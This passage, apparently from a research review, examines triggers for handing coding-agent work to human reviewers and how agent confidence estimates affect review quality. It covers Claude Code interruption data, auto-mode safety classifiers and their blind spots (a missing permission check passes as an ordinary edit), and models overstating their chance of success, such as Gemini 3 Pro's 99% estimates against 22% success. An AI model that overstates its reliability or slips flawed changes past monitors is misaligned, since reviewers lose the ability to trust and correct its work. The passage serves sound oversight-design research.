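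The questions the model was least confident about were also hard for people. The model answered 37.7% of them correctly, and people without help answered 28.4% correctly. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The improvement came mostly from people adopting good suggestions rather than catching mistakes.

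This experiment directly tested the second link, using stated confidence instead of interval width, and the link was weak. An engineer should do better, because the participants were ordinary people recruited online who had to answer difficult questions themselves, while the engineer checks finished code in a familiar company. Still, the experiment shows that the company can't assume a person will help just because the agent is unsure.

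A fixed cut-off can also fail when a model never reports confidence above it. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), models labelled educational material and gave a confidence score with each label. GPT-4o never gave a score above 0.9, so a rule that accepted only labels above 0.9 would have sent all its work to people. Sorting each model's tasks from least to most confident avoids this problem.

### Coding agents in everyday use

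Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on when a coding agent and its users stop work. It found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
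| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it didn't know | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | To do the next step by hand | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

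Many of these stops are for something a person can resolve quickly, such as a choice or a missing password. An interval for running time would not show which decision the agent needs. But 17% of interruptions were for slow or excessive work, which suggests that people already treat high cost or a long running time as a reason to step in.

The report doesn't show whether stopping led to better results, or how often Claude should have stopped and didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Claude classified the sessions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not read the underlying data.

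New users let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have replaced routine approval with closer attention to particular moments.

Companies have since moved further away from routine approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode has replaced approval prompts as the default on several plans. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar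 feature, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

These classifiers look for dangerous actions, which doesn't answer the engineer's question. They are unlikely to block a change that leaves a permission check out of the login service, because it is an ordinary edit within the project.

Most cost displays show spending so far, not a forecast. Replit (2025) announced that users could see an agent's costs as it worked. In a forum thread, *Pre-execution cost estimate / confirmation for expensive operations*, Cursor's staff told a user that exact estimates before a run are technically hard but rough ones are possible, and recommended spending limits and alerts. In another thread, *Task-Based Token Usage Estimation & Model Recommendation*, a user asked for a record of estimated against actual token use. A company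 would need that record to calibrate its forecasts, but the reply offered a summary of current use and automatic model selection instead. None of these sources connects a display or alert to the quality of the finished work.

### The triggers side by side

Stated confidence is the only trigger in the table with a test in which people took over the flagged items.

| Trigger | What it needs | When it can fire | Evidence |
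|---|---|---|---|
| Wide interval | A stated range | Before or during the run | Modest link between width and error on molecules; no trial with reviewers |
| High chance of passing a limit | A calibrated forecast and a meaningful limit | Before or during the run | Theory; replays with token budgets used a related rule |
| "Impossible" answer | A token or turn limit | During the run, usually late | In replays, stopped 44 of 125 failed coding runs with no false alarms |
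| Low stated chance of success | One extra question | At any time | On coding tasks, AUROC of 0.53–0.64 before the run and 0.51–0.87 after it; 0.4 points gained when people took over uncertain questions |
| Token probabilities | Access to them, and past runs with known results | While the model writes | Shaikh: AUROC of 0.76 by the end of short coding tasks |
| Report of no progress | A question at every step | During the run | Gao and colleagues: nearly matched a large model; no people involved |
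| Question from the agent | An agent that asks when unsure | During the run | Anthropic: more questions on complex tasks; no outcomes |
| Dangerous action | A classifier | Before each action | Cursor: share of chats interrupted; no data on code quality |
| Budget alert | A spending threshold | After the agent has spent the money | No published outcomes |

### How an estimate changes the review

Seeing the agent's estimate may affect how carefully the engineer checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with AI reviewers that compared figures in short business briefs with the companies' official filings. Reviewers that knew the briefs' true error rate let no wrong figures through. Reviewers that were told the rate was a tenth of its true value checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than the informed reviewers did, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the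 briefs. The experiment used one model with explicit costs, and Lijo warns that the results are not direct evidence about people.

The paper also has a mathematical model of checking. If a defect is present, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with mean κ. A defect costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes. When a share q of the drafts has a defect, the best checking time is:

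κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85%. If 30% of migrations have a defect, the engineer should spend about 18 minutes on each. An engineer who believes the rate is 3% will spend 6 minutes and let through ten times as many defects. Including the time lost to those defects, the company loses 33.5 minutes per migration. It would lose only 7 minutes if the engineer overestimated the defect rate tenfold, so an optimistic estimate does much more harm than a pessimistic one.

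On SWE-bench Pro, the loss from trusting a model's estimates could vary greatly between models. An engineer who trusted GPT-5.2 Codex's 73% estimate of success would expect a failure rate of 27%, when the actual rate was 65%, and would lose less than 3 minutes per task according to the formula. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the run averaged 99%, but only 22% of its runs succeeded. An engineer who trusted those estimates would lose about six hours per task.

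The model also shows how much evidence the company would need to stop checking runs with narrow intervals. To be 95% confident that the defect rate of these runs is below 0.85%, it would need 352 careful checks in a row without finding a defect. At two random checks a day, this would take 176 working days, and a new version of the agent could make the earlier checks irrelevant.

People also seem to respond to an AI's confidence, though less strongly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-rated confidence in their decisions was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was more certain. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least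 confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. An engineer who doesn't know the billing code may therefore be the most likely to accept the agent's assessment of it.

Reviewers may not check an AI's work more carefully after seeing it make mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels suggested by an AI, and seeing errors at the start hardly changed how they checked later labels. Bonuses for good performance made no meaningful difference either. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors.

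An estimate is probably more useful if it shows the reviewer where to look. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of highlights in AI-written code, cites a handwriting recognition experiment in which readers worked more slowly and missed fewer errors when the errors were highlighted. Those highlights marked known errors, and the study's title indicates that a model's token probabilities are a poorer guide. A single interval for the whole migration doesn't show the reviewer which part of the code to check. No published study seems to have measured how many defects reviewers find when they see an agent's interval.

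A trigger that fires whenever confidence falls below a fixed level can also cause many false alarms. In *Last Step Matters*, a 90% cut-off halfway through the run caught 96% of failures, but only because it flagged about 93% of all runs. At the end of the run, the same cut-off caught 76% of failures and flagged just over half of the runs. Under Lijo's model, a reviewer should spend less time on each item in a queue with few defects, which is dangerous when an unusually bad migration in that queue gets the same brief review.

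The company could avoid some of these effects by using the interval only to order the queue and hiding it from the engineer until they finish the review. The engineer might still guess that anything in the queue has a wide interval. The company could make that guess less reliable by mixing in a few randomly chosen runs, which it needs anyway to test the trigger.
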